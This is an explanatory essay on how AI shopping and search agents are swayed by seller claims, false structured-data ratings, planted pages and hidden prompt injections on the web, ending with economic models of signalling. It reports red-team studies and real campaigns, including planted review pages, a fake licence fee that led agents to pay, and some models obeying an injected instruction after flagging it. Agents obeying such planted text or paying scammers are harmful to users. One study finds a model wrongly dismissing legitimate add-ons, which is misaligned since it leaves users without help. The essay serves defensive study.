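Users can change how much a claim matters by telling the agent what to look for. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between real Amazon sellers offering the same product. Without guidance, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time. That rose to 70% when the researchers told it to focus on price. When they told it to focus on delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

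The models, which were mostly small or old, again differed in which sellers they favoured. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tended to choose sellers with low prices, and Mistral Nemo those with high ratings and positive feedback. The offers were real rather than randomised, so a seller with a high rating may also have been cheap or quick. The results are therefore weaker evidence than ACES of what caused the models' choices.

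Telling agents to ignore something worked less well. Allouah and colleagues told agents to disregard a product's position, but products at the top kept most of their advantage. In an experiment on news articles, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour particular publishers, but this had little effect. Giving an agent a new priority seems easier than removing an existing one.

This may help a shopper a little. An instruction to put price first also made the agents in ACES give less weight to the "Overall Pick" label. But a shopper who wants a kettle that lasts will have to let the agent consider reviews, and a false rating can then influence its choice.

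Another ACES experiment tested how sellers can adapt to buying agents. The researchers gave an AI system a screenshot of the mock shop and the market shares of all eight products, and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing any features. They compared 200 purchases before the rewrite with 200 after it.

On average, the rewrites raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. Each rewrite was a single attempt, and a real seller could keep trying until one worked.

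Buecheler and colleagues showed how such a search might go by measuring the price-equivalents of nine cues on five pairs of headphones, then retesting the strongest. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine. An honest seller could legitimately do the same with true statements, but a dishonest seller has an advantage because it can also choose from false ones.

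### Sellers that lie

Some sellers did lie in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation by Microsoft and Arizona State University. Sumsub (2025), an identity verification company, reports that 100 buying agents spent fake money in a market with 300 selling agents. Dishonest sellers manipulated the buyers with tactics that included fake reviews. The buyers also tended to accept the first offer that was good enough instead of comparing many, so a seller might gain as much from being first as from a good lie. According to the OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no real buyers lost anything.

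In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested how agents respond to false claims on the web. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each chose a brand that an imaginary attacker wanted the agent to recommend. They replaced one to three real search results with pages promoting the brand, then gave the results to agents running on 13 models. Another AI model judged whether the final answer recommended the brand.

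| What the attacker planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A search snippet that contradicts its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| False facts in hidden parts of a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

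The snippet is the short summary under a search result, which often comes from a description in the page's metadata. In this test, only the snippet promoted the brand, not the page itself. The agents recommended the brand in only seven of 572 attempts, and seven of the 13 models never recommended it. In 15 of the other 565 attempts, the agent still moved clearly towards the attacker's claim.

This is good news, but it doesn't prove that agents compare a snippet with its page and reject the snippet if the two disagree. The false claim was a line or two in one of ten results, so the agents may have given it little weight. Results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that the lack of support on the page mattered. That model recommended the brand in one of 44 cases (about 2%) when only the snippet promoted it, but in 39% of cases when the attacker planted one full page from the set designed to look like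 independent sources agreeing. The planted page also had other features that could have made it more convincing.

Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose to 55% with a second planted page and 77% with a third. Repeating a single page that posed as an authority made almost no difference. If shopping agents behave the same way, the kettle shop would gain little by repeating its 4.8 rating across its own site, and more by placing it on what look like three separate review sites. If the shop set up those sites itself, it would still be writing only on pages it controls.

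The choice of model had the largest effect. Across all the attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted brand, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. These rates apply only once the attacker's pages are in the search results, because the researchers put them there. On the real web, an attacker would have to get them there first, and would sometimes fail.

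### From visible text to structured data

In most of these experiments, a shopper could also see the claim. The main ACES experiment used screenshots, which can't contain JSON-LD, and the price-equivalents come from sentences in product descriptions. The results therefore apply to a hidden rating only by analogy. Their estimates of how far a claim moves an agent are relevant if the rating reaches the agent and the agent treats it like one on the page.

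In ACES, the researchers repeated the experiment without a web page, giving the agents the products as a ranked list in JSON, the format on which JSON-LD is based. Even without the layout and pictures, agents were more likely to choose a product labeled "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose one labeled "Sponsored", and a product's position still affected their choices. A product feed could reach an agent in much the same form, although the labels in the experiment came from the marketplace, not the seller.

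The result for Jev is closer still to self-declared metadata, because the seller made the claim. Jev normally received its two products in the same text prompt as the other models. When Buecheler and colleagues passed it the products as a structured object instead, the price-equivalent of the claim about 10,000 customers rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. On a $100 product, the same claim was worth $10.80 instead of $2. Perhaps Jev gives a claim more weight when the data around it is divided into fields. That is a guess, and one claim on one unusual model is not enough to conclude that structured data makes agents easier to mislead.

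By contrast, the snippet test by Chen and colleagues directly tested another kind of self-declared metadata, the page description, and found that a claim made only there almost never succeeded. But the agents in that test were recommending brands from search results, where a description competes with nine other results and several pages of text, while a rating in a product feed competes mainly with other sellers' ratings.

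In another test, the researchers hid false statements in places such as invisible page sections, labels for screen readers and HTML comments, but did not use schema.org markup. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 18.2% of these cases, against 2.3% when the same places contained instructions. On average across the 13 models, both rates were very low. Models can evidently use a hidden claim, but most models in this test were not persuaded.

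The Amazon experiment used ratings that Amazon collected rather than ones sellers declared, so it is less relevant to self-declared metadata than its use of ratings suggests.

A more direct experiment would show a shopping agent a page with a visible rating of 3.9 and a JSON-LD rating of 4.8, and then vary the price. ABxLab could probably be adapted for this, because it already rewrites pages' HTML. Unlike the chatbot tests by searchVIU and Williams-Cook, the experiment would also need to record the text each model received.

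### Influence and error

A seller's claim influences an agent if it changes the agent's choice. That choice is an error only if another product on offer would have suited the user better. People often report experiments that measure influence as if they measured error, but a claim may contain real information. If 10,000 people really chose a pair of headphones, that is some evidence that the headphones are good, and a sensible person might pay more for them.

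Buecheler and colleagues told their models nothing to suggest that any cue was false, and they treated every cue as true in the study. Their price-equivalents therefore don't show that GPT-4o overpaid. Whether $12.90 was too much depends on how well sales predict quality. Likewise, the "Overall Pick" label in ACES might be a useful guide if the marketplace awards it honestly.

Other results are easier to call errors because no new information was involved. Moving a product to the top row doesn't make it better, and neither does writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Yet GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones with the first sentence than for a matching pair with the second. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev treated the two sentences as equal, so not all AI models make this error. Rewriting a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o's preferences.

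An agent can also make an error while reasoning well. If most ratings are honest and buyers are usually happier with a kettle rated 4.8 than with one rated 4.2, the agent has good reason to prefer the 4.8, but it will choose the wrong kettle if that particular rating is false. Measurements of influence are therefore useful for studying deception even when every claim in them is true, because a false claim will have the same price-equivalent if the agent can't tell it from a true one.

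Rejecting everything would not solve the problem. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models for help finding add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. With unaltered search results, GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten questions properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons. When the researchers planted pages about an add-on that did not exist, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it all ten times and Claude never did. A measure that counted only successful attacks would therefore give Claude a perfect score and miss its failure to help with real add-ons. How much an agent should believe a claim it can't check depends on how much harm comes from accepting false claims and from rejecting true ones.

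Chatbots also make errors outside the laboratory. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites, such as ones impersonating real shops, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. Podqi's figures don't show what on those sites misled the chatbots, or whether metadata played any part.

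*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes the most recent shopping experiment, in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. This overall rate is a poor guide to what any one agent will do, because Claude Opus never bought the deal. If each model made the same number of runs and Claude Opus was one of the nine, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

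False claims can still mislead Claude models. In the search experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the planted brand in 12.5% of cases. Manic's deal was also obviously fake, so a careful agent could have spotted it, while the kettle shop's 4.8 rating from 2,310 reviews looks like thousands of honest ratings.

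## False claims and hidden instructions found on the web

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the misleading material themselves. Finding it on real websites is harder. The large searches so far have looked for hidden instructions, because a program can recognise many of them by their wording. False claims have been found mainly through scam reports and tests of what chatbots recommend.

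### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 copy of the web made by Common Crawl, a public archive. This half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers used a program to search for 3,963 phrases typical of hidden instructions and found 27,860 matches. After sorting and reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 (43%) as real instructions to AI systems. False matches included tutorials, code examples and news articles about this kind of attack.

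The researchers found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample of 1.2 billion addresses, 9,676 pages contained an instruction, or about one address in 124,000. The combined total can't be used to calculate a rate because it mixes a broad sample with a targeted search.

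Those pages were on only 285 hosts, with an average of 42 instructions each. An agent that read pages at random would seldom find one of these instructions, but shopping agents don't choose pages at random, and shopping was among the topics with higher rates even on some of the more popular sites.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the affected pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an instruction. Almost four-fifths of the cases were in the site operator's own content. Most of the others were in material that someone else had supplied to a platform, such as a job advert.

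### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by apparent aim. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than 15,387:

| Aim | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
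| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions were meant to make an AI system produce nonsense. The bot-detection instructions prompted AI systems to give a response that a person wouldn't, for example in a sign-up form, so that the site could tell bots from people. Many of these publishers wanted AI systems to leave them alone, almost the opposite of what the kettle shop wants.

The 1,521 cases about reputation, roughly a tenth of the total, are the most similar to the kettle shop. Of these, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, and 502 tried to get a positive review from the AI system. Another 542 tried to make it cite the page as a source, but all came from two hosts.

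About 70% of the 15,387 cases were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments, metadata, and the headers a server sends with a page. Page styling hid many of the rest. When the researchers loaded the remaining pages in January 2026, they could confirm only 236 instructions visible to a visitor.

Khodayari and colleagues also counted the cases in each part of the page. They found 1,716 (11.2%) in JSON objects, mostly JSON-LD, and 213 (1.4%) in meta tags. The number of hosts was similar, at 66 for JSON and 61 for meta tags, so JSON's higher count comes from hosts repeating an instruction across many pages. These figures include instructions with any aim, and don't show how many of the JSON-LD cases promoted a product.

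### How often AI models obeyed

The researchers chose 100 different instructions and tested them by giving the pages containing them to 13 AI models. Each model received each page in four forms and had to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
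|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the clues to where a sentence came from. HTML shows when an instruction is inside a comment or a hidden element, but in plain text the same instruction looks like part of the article. Many fetch tools convert pages to text before the model reads them, so they may remove those clues too.

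The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because those inputs were often too long for the model, which made runs fail. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. But small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the most likely to follow hidden instructions, so the real gap between HTML and plain text may be narrower than the table shows.

The snapshot runs give a fairer comparison because few of them failed. But the snapshot is built from the displayed page and may omit some of the hidden text, so the model may not have received those instructions.

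Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of runs and pointed it out in 25.1%. Small models pointed it out in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and then followed it anyway.

The researchers tested hidden instructions on agents summarising pages, which is a different task from buying products. They warn that agents doing other tasks could be more or less vulnerable, and they did not test whether an instruction would affect what an agent did later. Still, a dishonest shop might reasonably prefer a false rating to a hidden instruction, because small differences in ratings had large effects on agents' choices in the ACES experiment, though the two studies measured different things.

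### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published on 23 April, describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google searched for phrases typical of hidden instructions, used its Gemini model to judge whether they seemed out of place on the page, and had people check the results. Most phrase matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about hidden instructions.

The real instructions included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away or promote a business. Others were malicious, such as instructions to steal data or destroy files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

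Google did not publish the number of cases, so the 32% increase could be a rise from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also counted business promotion separately from the malicious category, so the figure does not show whether more sellers were hiding instructions.

Google found that some promotional instructions were becoming more sophisticated, including one that looked as if an automated search marketing tool had written it. If such tools become common, a shop could end up with hidden instructions on its pages without the owner knowing much about them.

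The security company Forcepoint ran its own scan. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. Copying could explain much of this repetition, as when site owners copied privacy codes for Internet Explorer from a blog post without any organisation behind them.

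### Two campaigns that used JSON-LD

The scans counted instructions but did not follow what happened on each site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, examines two fraudulent campaigns in detail. In *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, Paganini (2026) described both campaigns as active on 6 July. Each campaign put false claims in the JSON-LD and hidden instructions elsewhere on the page.

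The first campaign used a site that looked like software documentation. Its JSON-LD contained a claim that developers had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, along with a payment link. Hidden text elsewhere on the page contained instructions for AI agents to make the purchase.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a closed test environment with no real money at risk. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, so the test conditions were harsher than those in a well-designed shopping service should be.

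The false fee and the hidden instruction both encouraged payment, so the test can't show which one influenced the models. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured fields more weight than ordinary page text, but says this may vary between agents. Testing the same page without the JSON-LD would have been a useful comparison.

It is also unclear whether any agent had paid through the site. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The site offered human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person.

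The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site's JSON-LD listed DeBank as the site's name and the real DeBank website as its publisher. The site also contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one.

Zscaler gave the 26 models a fake DeBank site and asked which sites they would trust for DeBank. None accepted the fake when they also received the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it came with other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only site provided.

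A model could therefore easily reject the false publisher once it had the real DeBank site to compare it with, because that site exists independently of the page that made the claim. An agent can't check the kettle shop's review records this way, because there is no genuine copy to look up.

### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers

A site can also mislead an AI system without giving it instructions. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT had linked to fake websites imitating two British retailers, the shoe shop Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm. When Ask Silver asked for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, ChatGPT suggested products with prices and links, and some of the links led to fake shops offering discounts of up to 80%, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026).

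National Trading Standards, a UK consumer protection body, warned that the cloned sites took payment for products that never arrived. Its *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports that AI recommendations sent the sites hundreds of visitors a day, but does not explain how they were counted. The trade publication The Industry later found another Russell & Bromley clone through ChatGPT, according to *Fake Sites Infiltrate ChatGPT, Brands Move to Lock Down Product Data* in the newsletter ftw.pi.tv.

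It is not known how the clones got into ChatGPT's answers. National Trading Standards states as a fact that criminals are "poisoning" AI models by planting documents in their training data, but the research it cites is about whether such attacks can work in general, not about these shops. Ask Silver's Anna Jones called poisoning a possibility, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports it as something researchers suspect.

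ChatGPT appears to have found the clones through a web search rather than in its training data. It linked to them as sources, and OpenAI responded by removing them from its search index, which would not remove anything the model had learned during training.

An ordinary search could also have produced this result without any special trick. Russell & Bromley's original business stopped trading in January 2026, after Next bought the brand, and Jones thought scammers might be exploiting the confusion. The closure may have left fewer genuine pages for a search to find. This explanation fits Dunelm less well, because it still had its own website.

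Luo (2025) had already shown, in a presentation at the USENIX Security conference, that AI search tools could make this mistake. Tools based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o1 accepted a phishing site, an imitation built to steal from visitors, as the official site. Those models are now old, but the clones of June 2026 posed the same kind of problem.

The published accounts of the case do not mention structured data, and no source shows that it caused ChatGPT to recommend the clones. The fake shops may well have had some, because copying a shop's page can also copy its JSON-LD. The markup would then be part of the disguise, but its presence would not show that ChatGPT read it or gave it any weight.

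The warnings continued in November. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi tested where chatbots send shoppers, covering 6,795 answers. Some of the risky sites imitated shops that had closed. Landymore adds that smaller brands seemed most likely to lose their place to a scam site, and that questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to bring one up. Clones may do best when few genuine pages compete with them.

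On 26 November, the day before Black Friday, CBS News warned in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often could not tell them apart. The fake-deal test that Manic had just described makes the concern reasonable.

### What these counts miss

A scan can find an instruction because the instruction has to tell an AI system to do something. Only 43% of the phrase matches in Common Crawl were genuine, but a reviewer could usually tell which ones by reading the surrounding text. A false rating can't be detected this way, because the kettle shop's `"ratingValue": 4.8` looks the same whether its customers gave it 4.8 stars or 3.9.

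A scan like the one Khodayari and colleagues ran could flag the hidden instructions to AI systems in the two Zscaler campaigns, but nothing in the wording of a $3 fee or a publisher's name shows that it is false. If the attackers had left out the instructions and kept only the false claims, the same scan would probably not have flagged either site.

A program can detect some false claims by comparing the rating in the markup with the one on the screen, or by flagging an implausible number, such as Tinuiti's 18,449 reviews. These checks catch careless publishers but miss well-formed false claims, as the 2010 check of privacy codes did.

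The number of hidden instructions is therefore a poor measure of the amount of deception in metadata. By June 2026, at least a million domains used rating markup. If one in a thousand had an invented rating, that would be at least 1,000 domains, more than three times the 285 hosts with hidden instructions in the Common Crawl sample. The true share could be much higher or lower, and none of these scans could measure it.

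Even the count of instructions is a minimum. Khodayari and colleagues point out that their phrase list could miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. The count would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents while sending Common Crawl an ordinary page. Neither their study nor Google's covered most social media.

Crawls of public web pages don't include product feeds, which is a bigger gap for shopping. Only the company that receives a feed can search it for hidden instructions.

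Reports from customers don't fill the gap either, because they over-represent the most obvious frauds. Someone who pays a cloned shop and receives nothing knows that something is wrong, but someone who buys the kettle because of its false 4.8 rating still receives a kettle. If it turns out to be mediocre, they may assume that other customers liked it more, rather than suspect the rating.

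## How much weight an unverifiable claim deserves

An agent about to buy a kettle usually can't see the shop's review records, so it has to decide how much a claimed rating of 4.8 should count without knowing whether it is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, implies that the claim should count in a seller's favor only to the extent that good sellers make it more often than bad ones.

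### What a 4.8 is worth

Suppose 70% of the shops that sell kettles are good. After paying for the kettle, a user who buys from a good shop is €20 better off, while one who buys from a bad shop is €60 worse off, including the trouble of replacing it. Suppose also that 90% of the good shops and 80% of the bad ones declare a rating of 4.8.

Out of 1,000 shops, 700 are good and 630 of those declare 4.8. Of the 300 bad shops, 240 declare it too. So the chance that a shop with a declared 4.8 is good is

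P(good | claim) = 630 / (630 + 240) = 0.724

The claim has raised the agent's belief from 70% to 72.4%. Buying would still lose €2.07 on average (0.724 × €20 − 0.276 × €60), so the agent should not buy. Without the claim, the average loss would have been €4, and the agent would not have bought then either. The claimed 4.8 doesn't change the decision, so it is worth nothing to the buyer here.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a shop is good start at 7 to 3, and the agent multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how often good shops make the claim divided by how often bad shops do. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The number 4.8 doesn't enter the calculation, so a claim of 4.9 would count for just as much if shops made it with the same frequencies. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses Bayes' theorem in this form and calls a signal neutral if it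 is equally likely whatever the quality.

The agent breaks even when the shop has a 75% chance of being good, because the gains from three good purchases then cover the loss from one bad one. Raising that chance from 70% to 75% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9/7, or about 1.29. The declared rating would just meet that threshold if 70% of bad shops made the claim instead of 80%.

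A 4.8 rating that is nearly worthless when the shop declares it can be nearly decisive when a marketplace holds the reviews. If 90% of good shops but only 10% of bad ones can obtain a 4.8 there, the likelihood ratio is 9, and belief that the shop is good rises to 0.63/0.66, or 95.5%.

This calculation also gives the value of a check. If the agent starts again from 70% and ignores the shop's own rating, it doesn't buy without a check, and the user gains nothing. With a check, it buys only from shops that pass, and the user gains an average of 0.7 × 0.9 × €20 − 0.3 × 0.1 × €60 = €10.80. The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to €10.80 on the check, in money or in the user's time.

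### One claim in three places

The kettle shop's 4.8 rating may appear in its product feed, its JSON-LD and the text of its page. An agent that treats these as three independent pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.125 three times and gets a probability of 76.9%. It then buys, expecting to gain €1.49, but loses €2.07 on average. Two copies would give 74.7%, which is too low for the agent to buy.

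Multiplying is right only if each report adds information that the others don't. The shop's three reports all come from one database, so the second and third add nothing.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how AI models weigh reports whose errors are linked. Each model received six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly errors were linked between reports from the same source, so the researchers could compare each model's answer with the exact correct one.

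Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are pure copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the two middle values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies as about 2.9 independent reports. An agent that weighted the kettle shop's three statements that way would reach 76.7% and buy.

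Telling the model to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but hurt Haiku, Opus and Sol when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol had been weighting independent reports correctly, and the instruction made them discard evidence. It therefore suits the shop's three copies of one number, but would be a mistake for several laboratory tests that share a label.

These models also had information that a shopping agent won't get, because their prompt included how the reports were related. Wording is a poor guide to whether reports are independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, found that standard measures of similarity in meaning rated independent reports of an event nearly as close to the original as rewrites of it. An agent can tell that a shop's feed and page both come from the shop, but it would be much harder to tell that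 three review sites have the same owner.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating information from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for more credible ones. Their correction reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

A model can recognise a bad claim and still act on it. In Kawada and Kellis (2026), *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time in one kind of logic problem. Shopping is a different task, but the result is a reason to merge the shop's three copies in software before the model sees them, rather than rely on the model to discount them.

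### Hidden quality

In the example, the agent buys from nobody, although 70% of the shops would have served the user well. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how hidden quality can stop trade across a whole market in this way.

His example is used cars. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only the owner knows it. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

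Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives away. If agents see the same 4.8 rating on a kettle that lasts one year and a kettle that lasts ten, a shop can't charge more for the longer-lasting kettle and may stop stocking it.

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" lists institutions that counter buyers' uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Customers disappointed by a brand, for instance, can retaliate by not buying it again. A rating that the shop types in itself gives them nothing to retaliate against, especially if they never find out it was false.

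### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a claim can separate good from bad without anyone checking it. He imagined two groups of workers, one whose members each produce 1 unit of value for an employer and one whose members produce 2. The employer can't tell the groups apart but can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half.

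Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they are better off studying. Only the productive workers study, so the employer's rule identifies them correctly. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work.

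If education were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The kettle shop's rating has the same problem, because a bad shop can type 4.8 as easily as a good one. With a marketplace rating based on real orders, a good shop earns a high score by selling good kettles, while a bad shop has to improve its kettles or pay for false reviews.

Signals can be wasteful, though. Education in Spence's example makes nobody more productive, and the less productive workers are worse off than if nobody could signal. A marketplace badge that was expensive for honest shops to obtain could be wasteful in the same way.

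In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied messages that cost nothing to send, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose, for example, that a kettle's quality is between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants to spend an amount equal to the quality. An adviser knows the quality but wants the buyer to spend 0.1 more.

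The buyer can't believe an exact figure, because the adviser would always inflate it a bit. But the adviser can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. A buyer who hears "below" spends 0.15 and one who hears "above" spends 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the buyer to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the lower amount, and above it the higher one, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. As the adviser's bias grows, the dividing line moves down, and at a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero and no message is believable.

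The kettle shop is more biased than this adviser, since it wants the sale whether the kettle is good or bad. If shops could send some message without effort or penalty and it made agents more likely to buy, every shop would send it, and agents would then learn nothing from it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but the message conveys no information when their interests are completely opposed.

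The claim in the worked example still had a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, because a fifth of the bad shops didn't make the claim. Some of those shops may fear a fine or a ban, and others may not want to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are claims that a seller can withhold but not falsify.

### When silence is informative

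Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain the opposite case, in which the buyer can verify the claim. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the claim.

If the seller is silent, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, so it may as well give the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

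He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If the kettle shop displays five genuine reviews out of 41, an agent should assume that none of the other 36 is better than the worst of the five.

A buyer can treat a missing detail as a bad sign only if the seller couldn't get away with lying about it and the buyer knows that the seller has the information. A kettle's capacity meets both conditions, because the buyer can measure it with a jug and the shop can easily find it out. If the listing omits the capacity, the kettle is probably small.

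A false self-declared rating will probably go unnoticed, and a shop without a rating may just be new. Milgrom acknowledged that his disclosure result assumes the buyer can tell when a seller is withholding information. If the buyer can't, a shop with bad reviews can leave out its rating and look the same as a shop with no reviews.

In the worked example, 130 of the 1,000 shops don't declare a 4.8 rating, and 70 of those 130 (53.8%) are good. Not declaring the rating therefore lowers the agent's belief that a shop is good by 16 percentage points, while declaring it raises that belief by only 2.4. But if many of the shops that don't declare it are new, this penalty is unfair to them, and it gives an honest new shop a reason to invent a rating.

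Grossman thought a rational buyer would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. His example of an unverifiable claim is a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is very similar to calling a kettle best in class.

When quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggested guaranteeing something easy to observe, such as whether the product breaks. Suppose a shop promises to replace any €50 kettle that fails within two years. If 2% of its kettles fail, the promise costs €1 per kettle, and if 30% fail, it costs €15. A bad shop can still make the promise if it plans to disappear before paying, so the guarantee's value depends on how reliable the payer is.

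### Sellers respond to the rule

The share of bad shops that declare a 4.8, here 80%, depends on what agents do with the claim. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" models classification as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their own details at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will make a change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2. The Jury tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after everyone has responded to it.

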